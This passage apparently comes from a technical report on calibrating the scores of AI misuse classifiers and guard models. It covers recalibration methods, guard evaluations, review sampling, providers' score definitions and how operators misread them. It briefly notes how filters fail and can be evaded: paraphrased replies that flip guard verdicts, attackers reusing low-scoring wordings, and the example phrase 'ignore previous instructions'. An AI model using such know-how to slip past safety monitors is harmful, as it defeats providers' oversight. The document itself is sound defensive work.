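To estimate how likely it is that a user is malicious, the provider would start from the log-odds that a randomly chosen user is malicious and add the logarithm of each exchange's likelihood ratio. Adding the corrected z values instead would count the low base rate once per exchange. Adding the logarithms assumes that a user's exchanges are independent, so it double-counts evidence they share, as naive Bayes does. If a virologist asked ten similar questions, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 59,049, although the tenth question adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

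### Estimating how much misuse there is

Calibrated scores add up to the expected number of misuse cases, but the hypothetical filter's raw scores add up to about 35,500 a day, 355 times the actual number, 100.

A provider can also estimate the number from the flags, if it knows the filter's error rates and handles N exchanges a day:

misuse = (flags − false positive rate × N) / (recall − false positive rate)

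Correcting the number of flags for the classifier's error rates gives a poor estimate of the number of misuse exchanges when misuse is rare. If a classifier with a false positive rate of 5.5% and a recall of 95% flags 55,090 of one million exchanges, the estimate is about 100. If the provider had measured the false positive rate as 5.4%, the estimate would be about 1,200, and at 5.6% it would be below zero. No provider can rely on a test set to measure the rate on live traffic that precisely. Providers have to label some of the flagged exchanges, and they can also use those labels to recalibrate the scores.

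### How recalibration works

Recalibration leaves the classifier unchanged and replaces each score with an estimate of the probability of misuse at that score. The provider first collects labelled exchanges that the classifier was not trained on. It then chooses a type of function and fits its parameters to minimize log loss on those labels. After checking the fitted function on labelled exchanges it has set aside, the provider applies it to every new score.

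Four methods are common. Here s is the score and z is its log-odds, ln[s / (1 − s)]:

- Temperature scaling: p = σ(z / T)
- Platt scaling: p = σ(a × z + b)
- Beta calibration: p = σ(a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s) + c), where a and b are not negative
- Isotonic regression: p = a step function that fits the labels best without ever falling as s rises

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, z, by a single parameter, T. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. For example, naive Bayes with equal priors counted the phrase "ignore previous instructions" three times and gave it a z of 6.9, which is a score of 0.999. A T of 3 reduces z to 2.3 and the score to 0.91, the correct value. But temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

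Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it can correct for the base rate. In the running example, correcting only for the base rate means setting a = 1 and b = −9.2.

Beta calibration adjusts scores near 0 and scores near 1 separately. If a and b are equal, it is the same as Platt scaling.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose a provider labels 100 exchanges at each of three scores and finds 3 cases of misuse at 0.7, 1 at 0.8 and 8 at 0.9. Misuse is less common at 0.8 than at 0.7, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a probability of 4 in 200, or 2%. Exchanges that score 0.9 get 8%.

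#### A worked case

Suppose that the provider somehow knew the correct label for every exchange in the running example. Fitting each method to the invented filter's three scores gives these probabilities:

| Score | Actual share of misuse | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 86% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.04% | 58% | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 0.001 | 0.0005% | 0.3% | 0.000004% | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |

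The best temperature is about 1.2, and it hardly helps, because scores of 0.6 and 0.9 have to stay above 0.5.

For Platt scaling, the best values are a = 1.39 and b = −7.57. A score of 0.9 has a z of 2.2, so

a × z + b = 1.39 × 2.2 − 7.57 ≈ −4.5

σ(−4.5) ≈ 0.011

This is far closer to the truth than 0.9. But at the lowest score, the fitted probability is more than 100 times too low. It implies the filter misses about one case a month, when it actually misses five a day. A straight line in z can't match all three groups, and the fit mostly follows the two that contain 95 of the 100 cases.

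Isotonic regression matches all three because the actual shares rise with the score. Beta calibration matches them because it has three parameters and there are only three scores to fit. A real filter gives thousands of different scores, and no method would fit them all exactly. With few labels, isotonic regression can be the least reliable of the four. If a range of low scores contains no labelled misuse, it gives that range a probability of zero.

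### Measured effects

Hu fitted one temperature to each of six general-purpose language models, using half of the benchmark items, and measured ECE on the other half. Over 20 random splits, this reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model, without changing any labels or the order of the items by confidence. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62.

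These conditions were close to ideal for temperature scaling because both halves came from the same pool, in which about half of the items were harmful. Hu concludes that a provider can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on a validation set. This would be true on live traffic only if the validation set had the same share of misuse as that traffic, and even then one temperature might not be enough, as the worked case shows.

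Liu and colleagues found much smaller gains when the temperature came from other data. They fitted it on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, and applied it to other benchmarks. For three guards, they also fitted a temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix, one of the collections used for testing. The table gives ECE on the WildGuardMix test sets.

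| Guard and task | Before | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, requests | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2, requests | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, requests | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard, replies | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2, replies | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, replies | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

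A hundred relevant labels improved calibration more than 450 less relevant ones, which made it worse in two cases. But even the relevant labels reduced ECE by only 18% to 30%, so overconfidence that one temperature can fix explains only part of these guards' calibration error.

There is less evidence for beta calibration. In *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026) report that it improved the calibration of naive Bayes classifiers on three medical data sets. The medical conditions in those data sets are far more common than misuse. For example, 268 of the 768 people in the diabetes data had the disease.

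#### Recalibrating without labels

Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labelled set. The provider gives the guard a blank input, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias. For each real input, the provider then divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank input, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

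Llama Guard 3, for example, gives a blank request a 90.5% probability of being safe and 9.5% of being unsafe. Contextual calibration therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 90.5 / 9.5, or about 9.5, for every request. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.70, so this method, unlike temperature scaling, can change the label.

Contextual calibration reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) on requests for five of the six guards, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. It raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard assigns a 99.5% probability of "safe" to a blank request, so the method multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by about 200. On replies, the method raised ECE for seven of the nine guards, including MD-Judge, whose ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

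The gains on requests may not carry over to live traffic. Two of the seven test sets contain only harmful requests, so raising every misuse score helps on them. ToxicChat is closer to live traffic, since about 87% of its prompts are harmless. The method raised the ECE of Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat from 14.5% to 21.7% and that of WildGuard from 19.8% to 39.0%.

Batch calibration, another method that needs no labels, estimates a guard's bias from its average output on a batch of real inputs. It increased average ECE on requests for all six guards. Liu and colleagues suspect that the unequal shares of safe and unsafe content in the test sets caused this. The imbalance would be much greater where misuse is rare, and an exchange with an average score would get a recalibrated score of 0.5, although almost all such exchanges are harmless.

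### What recalibration cannot repair

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration keep the scores in the same order as long as their parameters are positive. Isotonic regression can change the order only by creating ties. So none of these methods lets a filter catch more misuse at the same false positive rate.

Recalibrating with a function of the score also cannot fix the scores of two exchanges that should match but don't. Pinneri and Louizos (*Guarding the Meaning*, 2025) describe a guard that rated one polite refusal 98% likely to be safe and a differently worded refusal only 41%. They tested six guards on paraphrased replies. Among replies that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe.

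Fixing this requires training. Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give all paraphrases of a reply a similar score. This reduced ECE by up to 40%, although the training did not aim at calibration. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning and deserved a different score.

Recalibration also goes out of date. If misuse triples and nothing else changes, a provider that uses Platt scaling can correct for this by adding ln 3, or about 1.1, to the intercept b. If the kinds of misuse or harmless traffic change, the provider needs new labels to recalibrate. Attackers can cause such a change deliberately by reusing a wording that gets a low score.

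### How many labels recalibration needs

The number of labelled misuse cases largely determines how precise the estimates can be. With 100 cases from a random sample, the estimated share of misuse has a margin of error of about 20% of its value. With 10 cases, the margin is about 60%.

At the invented filter's precision of 0.17%, a provider would have to review about 58,000 randomly chosen escalations to find 100 cases of misuse. That is more than a day's escalations, and reviewing them at one minute each would take one person about 120 working days.

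#### Sampling more heavily among high scores

The provider can find misuse faster by reviewing more of the exchanges with high scores. Suppose that it reviews all 5,090 exchanges that score 0.9 in a day and a random tenth of the 50,000 that score 0.6:

| Score | Reviewed | Misuse found (expected) | Weight | Estimated misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5,090 | 75 | 1 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 5,000 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
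| Total | 10,090 | 77 | | 95 |

It finds 77 cases in 10,090 reviews, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 17. Finding 100 cases therefore takes about 13,100 reviews instead of 58,000.

The provider weights each reviewed exchange by one divided by its chance of being chosen. An exchange from the group sampled at 1 in 10 counts ten times, whether it is misuse or harmless. Without the weights, misuse would seem to make up 0.76% of escalations, over four times the true share. The provider also multiplies each exchange's log loss by its weight when fitting the recalibration function.

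The estimate for the score of 0.6 is now less certain because it depends on about two cases. On roughly one day in seven, reviewers would find none and the estimate would be zero. To estimate the total as precisely as possible from a fixed number of reviews, the provider should make the sampling rate proportional to the standard deviation of the labels in each group. Here, the provider would sample the group at 0.9 at about six times the rate of the group at 0.6.

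The second stage can narrow the search further. It flags 500 exchanges a day, of which 90 are misuse, so reviewers would find 100 cases in about 556 reviews of its flags. The provider still has to sample the 54,590 escalations that the second stage clears, or its labels would leave out all the misuse that stage misses. If reviewers read 1 in 20 of these, they would find one of the five cases missed each day about every four days, and each would count as 20 cases.

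None of this helps much with the exchanges that the first stage doesn't escalate, where only about 1 in 189,000 is misuse.

Weighting also cannot correct mistaken labels. If reviewers wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 harmless escalations as misuse, the day's traffic would seem to contain 55 extra cases, and the estimated precision would rise from 0.17% to 0.27%. Having a second reviewer check every exchange marked as misuse would remove most of these errors and take little time, because so few exchanges are marked.

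Calibrating scores separately for each kind of harm is harder still. If only one exchange a day is a request for malware, collecting 100 real cases takes 100 days even if reviewers find every one. A provider that cannot wait can calibrate the classifier on test attacks and harmless live traffic, then correct for an estimated base rate. The accuracy of the resulting probabilities depends on that estimate and on how closely the test attacks resemble real ones.

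## How to tell operators what a score means

Recalibrating the scores leaves open how to present them to reviewers, who may know nothing about base rates or balanced training sets. Reviewers can misread a score of 0.9 in at least four ways, which lead to different mistakes.

### Four ways to misread a score of 0.9

#### A 90% chance of misuse

In the running example, 75 of the 5,090 exchanges that score 0.9 each day are misuse, or about 1 in 68. The rate would be about 1 in 1,100 for a filter calibrated on balanced data. An operator who reads 0.9 as a 90% risk of misuse might have the system refuse every exchange with that score. The system would then refuse 5,015 harmless exchanges a day to stop 75 cases of misuse.

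This misreading can also make reviewers' labels less accurate. A reviewer who expects nine out of ten exchanges to be misuse, and finds 60 harmless ones in a row, may start marking doubtful exchanges as misuse. Another may decide that the filter is broken and clear the rest without reading them.

If a moderation service flags an image that scores below 0.5, its threshold for that category must be lower than 0.5. Some operators still treat 0.5 as the dividing line. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether to allow an image that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged if its score was below 50%. That rule would have overridden every flag the service raised at a score below 0.5.

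#### A 90% chance that the user is malicious

The score describes one exchange, but an operator who reads it as a judgement of the person may suspend an account after a single high score. About 0.5% of harmless exchanges in the running example score 0.9. If those errors fell at random, someone who had 20 harmless exchanges a day would have a 95% chance of getting at least one such score within 30 days. In practice the errors would fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security researchers.

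Even a confirmed case of misuse does not prove that the account holder is malicious. Someone may have stolen the account, or an AI agent may have copied a harmful instruction from a web page. OpenAI lists intervening with accounts that submit flagged content as one use of its moderation results. A decision to intervene should depend on the account's history and a reading of the exchanges, as well as the scores.

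#### A measure of severity

*Discourse Google Perspective API*, the documentation for a plugin that screens forum posts, describes a score as a "confidence level of post toxicity" and adds that a score of 1 "means extremely toxic". The first phrase is about how sure the classifier is, and the second is about how bad the post is. An operator who mistakes confidence for severity will review obvious but minor cases before doubtful ones that could be far more serious.

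Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, uses two sentences to show how the probability that content is unsafe differs from its severity. "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but a reader might consider the second sentence more severe.

#### A number that means the same everywhere

A score of 0.9 can mean different things for different kinds of harm, classifier versions and languages, yet an operator may use it as the threshold for all of them. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) tested Perspective, a Google service that scores the toxicity of comments. It scored German text as more toxic than the same text in English, so a moderator using one threshold would act against about four times as many tweets and users when scoring the German text as when scoring its English translation.

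One model can produce two numbers that are both called confidence. Hu recorded the probability each language model gave its chosen answer, and also asked the model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The stated confidence was better calibrated for every model. An operator who sees "confidence: 0.9" therefore needs to know which of the two it is.

### How providers describe their scores

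Some of this confusion comes from providers' documentation. Providers use the same words for different quantities, and OpenAI has changed its description of the same field.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that scores text and images in 13 categories of harm. A DeepLearning.AI forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes an older description in which OpenAI called these numbers raw scores that "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

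In September 2024, OpenAI announced a new model in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), saying its "calibrated scores" more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies. In a forum version of the announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI added that thresholds set with one model should work very similarly with later ones.

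OpenAI's current guide is more cautious. It describes a score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in a category, and warns that policies based on scores "may need recalibration over time". Recalibration here seems to mean choosing new thresholds. The guide also advises developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

Changing models can move scores a long way. A user who replied to the 2024 announcement posted scores from the old and new models side by side, apparently for the same input:

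| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Violence | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Graphic violence | 0.46 | 0.18 |

An operator with a threshold of 0.4 for graphic violence would have flagged this input under the old model and passed it under the new one. With a threshold of 0.5 for harassment, the reverse would have happened. The new scores may be more accurate, and this is only one input, but it shows why an operator should not reuse an old threshold with a new model without testing it.

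OpenAI has published little that would let an operator check the claim that its scores are calibrated. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports only AUPRC, which averages precision over different levels of recall, with values from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. AUPRC depends on how the scores rank the test examples and on how common harmful content is among them, so an operator can't use it to tell how often text that scores 0.9 is harmful or how much harmless text the service flags.

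#### Google

Google's Gemini API sorts content into four bands by its probability of being unsafe: negligible, low, medium and high. Developers choose which bands to block. Google states that these filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, not on its severity. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

An earlier version of Google's guide described a safety rating for each request. Under the current version, a blocked request returns an error code that gives only a general reason, such as "safety". Google AI Studio, the company's website for trying out prompts, still shows the category and the probability band.

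Google Cloud provides separate scores for probability and severity. In one example from its *Safety and content filters*, a response has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content, in the "high" band, but a severity score of 0.43, in the "medium" band. Separating the scores helps prevent operators from mistaking probability for severity, but the band names can still mislead them. Other examples label a probability score of 0.23 "negligible" and one of 0.72 "medium", although few people would call a literal 23% risk negligible.

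Some of the details conflict. Google Cloud states that scores are rounded to one decimal place, yet its examples have many more. With rounding, 0.95 would appear as 1.0, which looks like certainty. The guide also gives blocking by severity, which uses both scores, as the default method. Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*, an older reference page in a collection the company no longer updates, lists probability as the default.

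Two operators with the same threshold could see different results if one uses the probability method and the other uses the severity method. Suppose a response has a low probability score and a high severity score, and both operators block only the "high" band. The severity method blocks the response, while the probability method lets it through. The Google Cloud console, the website where customers change their settings, offers only the probability method.

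#### AWS

In June 2026 Amazon Web Services began offering scores for individual safety checks. According to its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), developers can use the scores to decide whether to block, pass, retry or log each step of an AI agent's work. An agent may take dozens of steps for a single request, so a developer who misreads the score once can build the mistake into every step, with no reviewer to catch it.

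A score's name can mislead operators. AWS's *Score definitions* describes a "severity score" but defines it as how strongly the content matches the definition of a category, so a petty but unmistakable insult could score 1.0. AWS adds that the score does not measure how certain the model is. For personal data, such as names and addresses, AWS provides a separate confidence score that does measure certainty.

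#### Perspective

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, designed Perspective's scores to estimate the probability that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. A score of 0.9 means about nine readers in ten would find the comment toxic. The scores could be perfectly calibrated in that sense even if none of the comments broke a platform's rules.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will run only until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service. Those customers will have to choose new thresholds, because the new service's scores will probably measure something else.

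| Service | Name of the number | What the provider means by it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Category score | The model's confidence that the content belongs to a category |
| Gemini API | Probability, in four bands | How likely the content is to be unsafe |
| Google Cloud | Probability score and severity score | How likely the response is to involve a harm, and how harmful it might be |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Severity score | How strongly the content matches a category |
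| Perspective | Probability score | How likely a reader is to find the comment toxic |

A score of 0 can mean that the service did not score the content. When a developer submits an image without text, OpenAI returns 0 for categories it can check only in text, such as harassment. React Native Firebase, a software library that connects apps to Gemini, also defaults to 0 when the service provides no probability score, according to its *SafetyRating* reference page. An operator who reads those zeros as "safe" will count unscored content as harmless.

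None of the definitions in the table gives the share of flags that are misuse on a particular customer's service. The company that runs the service has to measure that share and tell its own operators.

### How people use stated confidence

The most useful experiments come from other fields, and most used volunteers or online workers. So they are better evidence about how people respond to numbers in general than about how often trained misuse reviewers make a particular mistake.

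#### When the confidence is accurate

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model gave advice, and some participants also saw its confidence in each prediction. Those participants sensibly followed the model more often when its confidence was high, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

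The researchers explain that knowing when to doubt a model helps only if the person can do better in those cases. Participants had the same census data as the model and little other information. A misuse reviewer who can see the account's history and understands the policy may gain more from a good confidence figure, while one who only rereads the text the classifier read may gain very little.

#### When the confidence is wrong

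Li, Yang and colleagues tested how people respond when a model's stated confidence is too high or too low (*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, 2024). Participants found it hard to notice the error, relied on the model at the wrong times and made worse decisions. In a second experiment, telling participants how well calibrated the model was helped them recognise a badly calibrated one, but they then trusted it too little, and their decisions did not improve.

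Seeing a score may also shift a reviewer's own judgement towards it. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li et al., 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's confidence, and that this effect could last after the AI was no longer involved. The effect was weaker when participants were told immediately whether each decision was correct. Misuse reviewers rarely get such feedback, because nobody can tell them the right answer to a doubtful case.

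However, exaggerated confidence can sometimes help people more than accurate confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of interactions to model how people respond to advice, then made the AI's stated confidence more extreme. In experiments with hundreds of people on four tasks involving images, text and tables, this improved their final answers. People tend to give advice too little weight, and the exaggeration made up for it.

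This is an objection to the idea that calibrated numbers are always best for human readers, but it doesn't support showing a raw misuse score. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their exaggeration to fit how people used the advice, whereas a raw score of 0.9 in the running example is about 61 times too high because of how developers trained and used the filter. People who ignore base rates will also tend to overestimate the risk behind a flag, so a helpful distortion might have to understate the risk instead. A provider would need to run its own experiment to find out.

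#### Percentages and counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave students problems like this one. In a screening programme, 1% of women have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. How likely is a woman with a positive test to have cancer?

Other participants got the same facts as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%. Over 15 problems of this type, participants found the right answer by sound reasoning 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts.

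Later studies found the same effect, but with lower success rates. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) estimates that using counts instead of probabilities raises the share of correct answers from about 4% to about 24%.

If a provider gives operators the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate, operators have to work out for themselves how likely a flagged item is to be misuse. Counts would make this easier, but it is better for the provider to do the calculation and report the result, which here is about 2 in 1,000.

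#### When targets are rare

Telling reviewers that almost every escalation is harmless could make them careless. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Hiding the rate would probably not prevent this, because reviewers learn from experience how rare misuse is. Only 1 in 580 first-stage escalations is misuse, which makes it even rarer than the tools were. The provider can mix known examples of misuse into the queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, as airports do with images of weapons. It must exclude those examples when it measures precision.

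Misuse that reviewers miss also lowers the measured rate. If they missed 30% of the misuse among the escalated exchanges, the measured rate would be 1.2 in 1,000 when the true rate was 1.7.

### What to put on the screen

A provider has five main options. The best one depends on whether the reader is a reviewer, an analyst or an engineer.

#### Only the decision

The simplest display is the word "escalated", which accurately describes what the first stage has done and leaves operators no number to misread. OpenAI similarly advises developers to start with the yes-or-no flag, then look at the scores for logging, routing and review.

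The drawback is that operators lose information they could use. In the running example, exchanges that score 0.9 are about 37 times as likely to be misuse as those that score 0.6, but the two would look identical to operators. Operators also cannot tell how close an exchange was to the threshold. A participant in the forum thread about flagged images wanted OpenAI to return the threshold with the score, because otherwise developers could only guess it.

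#### A rank

The provider can sort the queue by score or show each exchange's position in it. Neither option needs labels, and both require only that the scores be in the right order.

Some exchange will always rank first, even on a day with no misuse. Percentiles are particularly easy to misread. In the running example, an exchange that scores 0.9 is in the top 0.5% of traffic, so the screen might show "99.5th percentile". An operator could mistake that for near certainty, although only about 1 in 68 of these exchanges is misuse. Sorting the queue without showing the rank avoids this problem and keeps most of the benefit of ranking.

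#### Bands with measured frequencies

The provider can divide the scores into a few bands and show how many exchanges in each turned out to be misuse. For the invented filter, the provider would report "about 15 in 1,000" for the higher band and "about 0.4 in 1,000" for the lower one. Operators can compare the two directly because both are out of 1,000. Measuring two or three bands also takes far fewer labels than calibrating every score.

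Score bands work less well when they have only verbal names. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood terms such as "very likely" from reports on climate change. People interpreted the terms as less extreme probabilities than the scientists intended, and understood them better when a numerical range appeared beside the words.

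A verbal band can also be wrong on different traffic. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a tool that scores texts from 0 to 100 for misinformation risk and sorts them into six bands. For scores of 80 or above, its verdict begins "Very likely misinformation". The researchers built the tool from 764 texts, 395 of them false. If the index is calibrated on that mix and only 1% of a platform's texts are misinformation, a text scoring 80 has about a 4% chance of being misinformation.

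Small samples are another weakness. Spitale and Germani held back 153 texts for testing, an average of about 25 per band. If 23 of 25 texts in a band were false, the actual share of false texts for that band could be anywhere from about 75% to 98%.

*FakeSpotter* has one feature worth copying, a separate caution index that rises when repeated assessments disagree, when the text seems ironic, or when two methods of estimating the risk give different answers. A higher index means the reader should interpret the risk estimate with more care, but it doesn't change the estimate. A misuse screen could put a similar mark on exchanges in a rare language or of unusual length. The mark would not reveal an error in the base rate, though, because such an error affects every exchange.

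#### A recalibrated probability

A provider can show the estimated risk of each exchange, such as "1.5% (1.2% to 1.9%)". Analysts and software need probabilities like this to weigh likelihood against severity or to add up risks.

Showing reviewers the extra detail may do more harm than good. It can make an uncertain estimate look exact, and the difference between 0.04% and 0.09% will not change how anyone reads an exchange. The range is also easy to misunderstand. A range of 1.2% to 1.9% estimates the average rate among all exchanges with that score, and the risk of a particular exchange may fall outside it. The probabilities also take many labels to estimate and go out of date, usually without any visible sign.

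#### The raw score with a warning

Keeping the raw score and adding a line such as "this is not a probability" takes almost no work. Engineers need raw scores to find faults and compare thresholds, so the provider has to store them.

Warnings sometimes work, but their type and design matter a great deal. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Those warnings interrupted people and made them choose whether to continue. A sentence beside a score doesn't interrupt reviewers, and if it appears on hundreds of exchanges a day, they will probably soon stop reading it.

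Even reviewers who read the warning learn only what the score does not mean. In the second experiment of a 2024 study by Li, Yang and colleagues, people who learned that the AI's confidence was unreliable did not make better decisions. People may need to know what a score means before they can use it.

Warnings also get lost when software passes a score from one system to another. OpenAI's current guide calls its moderation scores only the model's confidence, but *OpenAI Moderation*, the documentation for a Mozilla.ai tool that calls OpenAI's service, describes them as calibrated. A score on a screen may have passed through several such tools, so its name should describe what it is. An engineer is less likely to misread "filter 3 raw score" than "probability" or "confidence".

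#### A display for each reader

Reviewers should see score bands, each labeled with the measured frequency of misuse in that band, in a queue sorted by estimated risk and the severity of the suspected harm. They should also see the type of harm, named separately. Analysts can use recalibrated probabilities, shown with the date the provider last checked them. Raw scores belong in engineering logs.

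Nobody seems to have tested this combination on misuse reviewers. A provider could give two groups of reviewers the same exchanges with different displays and compare how much misuse they find, how many harmless exchanges they mark as misuse and how long they take. It could also ask the reviewers how many of the next 1,000 flagged exchanges they expect to be misuse, and count a display as having failed if its group's answers are far from 2.

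### A sample notice

Suppose the provider in the running example measured its first-stage filter in September 2026. Reviewers read a random sample of 5,000 of the month's escalated exchanges that scored 0.9 and found 74 cases of misuse. They also read a random sample of 8,000 that scored 0.6 and found 3. Weighted by the number of exchanges at each score, these results give an overall misuse rate of 1.7 in 1,000. At one minute per exchange, the reading would take one person about 27 working days.

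The notice below is for people who see first-stage flags. Exchanges that the second stage has also flagged need a separate notice, because about 18 in 100 of them are misuse.

About 2 in every 1,000 exchanges that this filter escalates are misuse (likely range 1 to 3). The rate is about 15 per 1,000 (12 to 19) in band A, where the raw score is 0.9, and about 0.4 per 1,000 (0.1 to 1.1) in band B, where the raw score is 0.6. These figures apply to version 3 of the filter at its current threshold. They are based on 13,000 randomly chosen exchanges from 1 to 30 September 2026, in which reviewers found 77 cases of misuse and may have overlooked others. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of misuse. The score also does not show whether the user is malicious or how serious the harm would be, and it should not be compared with scores from other filters, other kinds of harm or earlier versions.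 Operators should read each flagged exchange and judge it by the policy, because the score alone is not grounds for refusing a request, suspending an account or reporting a user. The filter also misses some misuse, so an exchange without a flag does not prove that a user is harmless. We will measure the figures again by 31 December 2026, or sooner if we change the filter, its threshold or the AI model it guards, if we open the service to new groups of users or new languages, if reviewers report a new kind of attack, or if the number of second-stage flags changes by more than a quarter for a week. After that date or any of these changes, the old figures should be treated as out of date until we have new ones.
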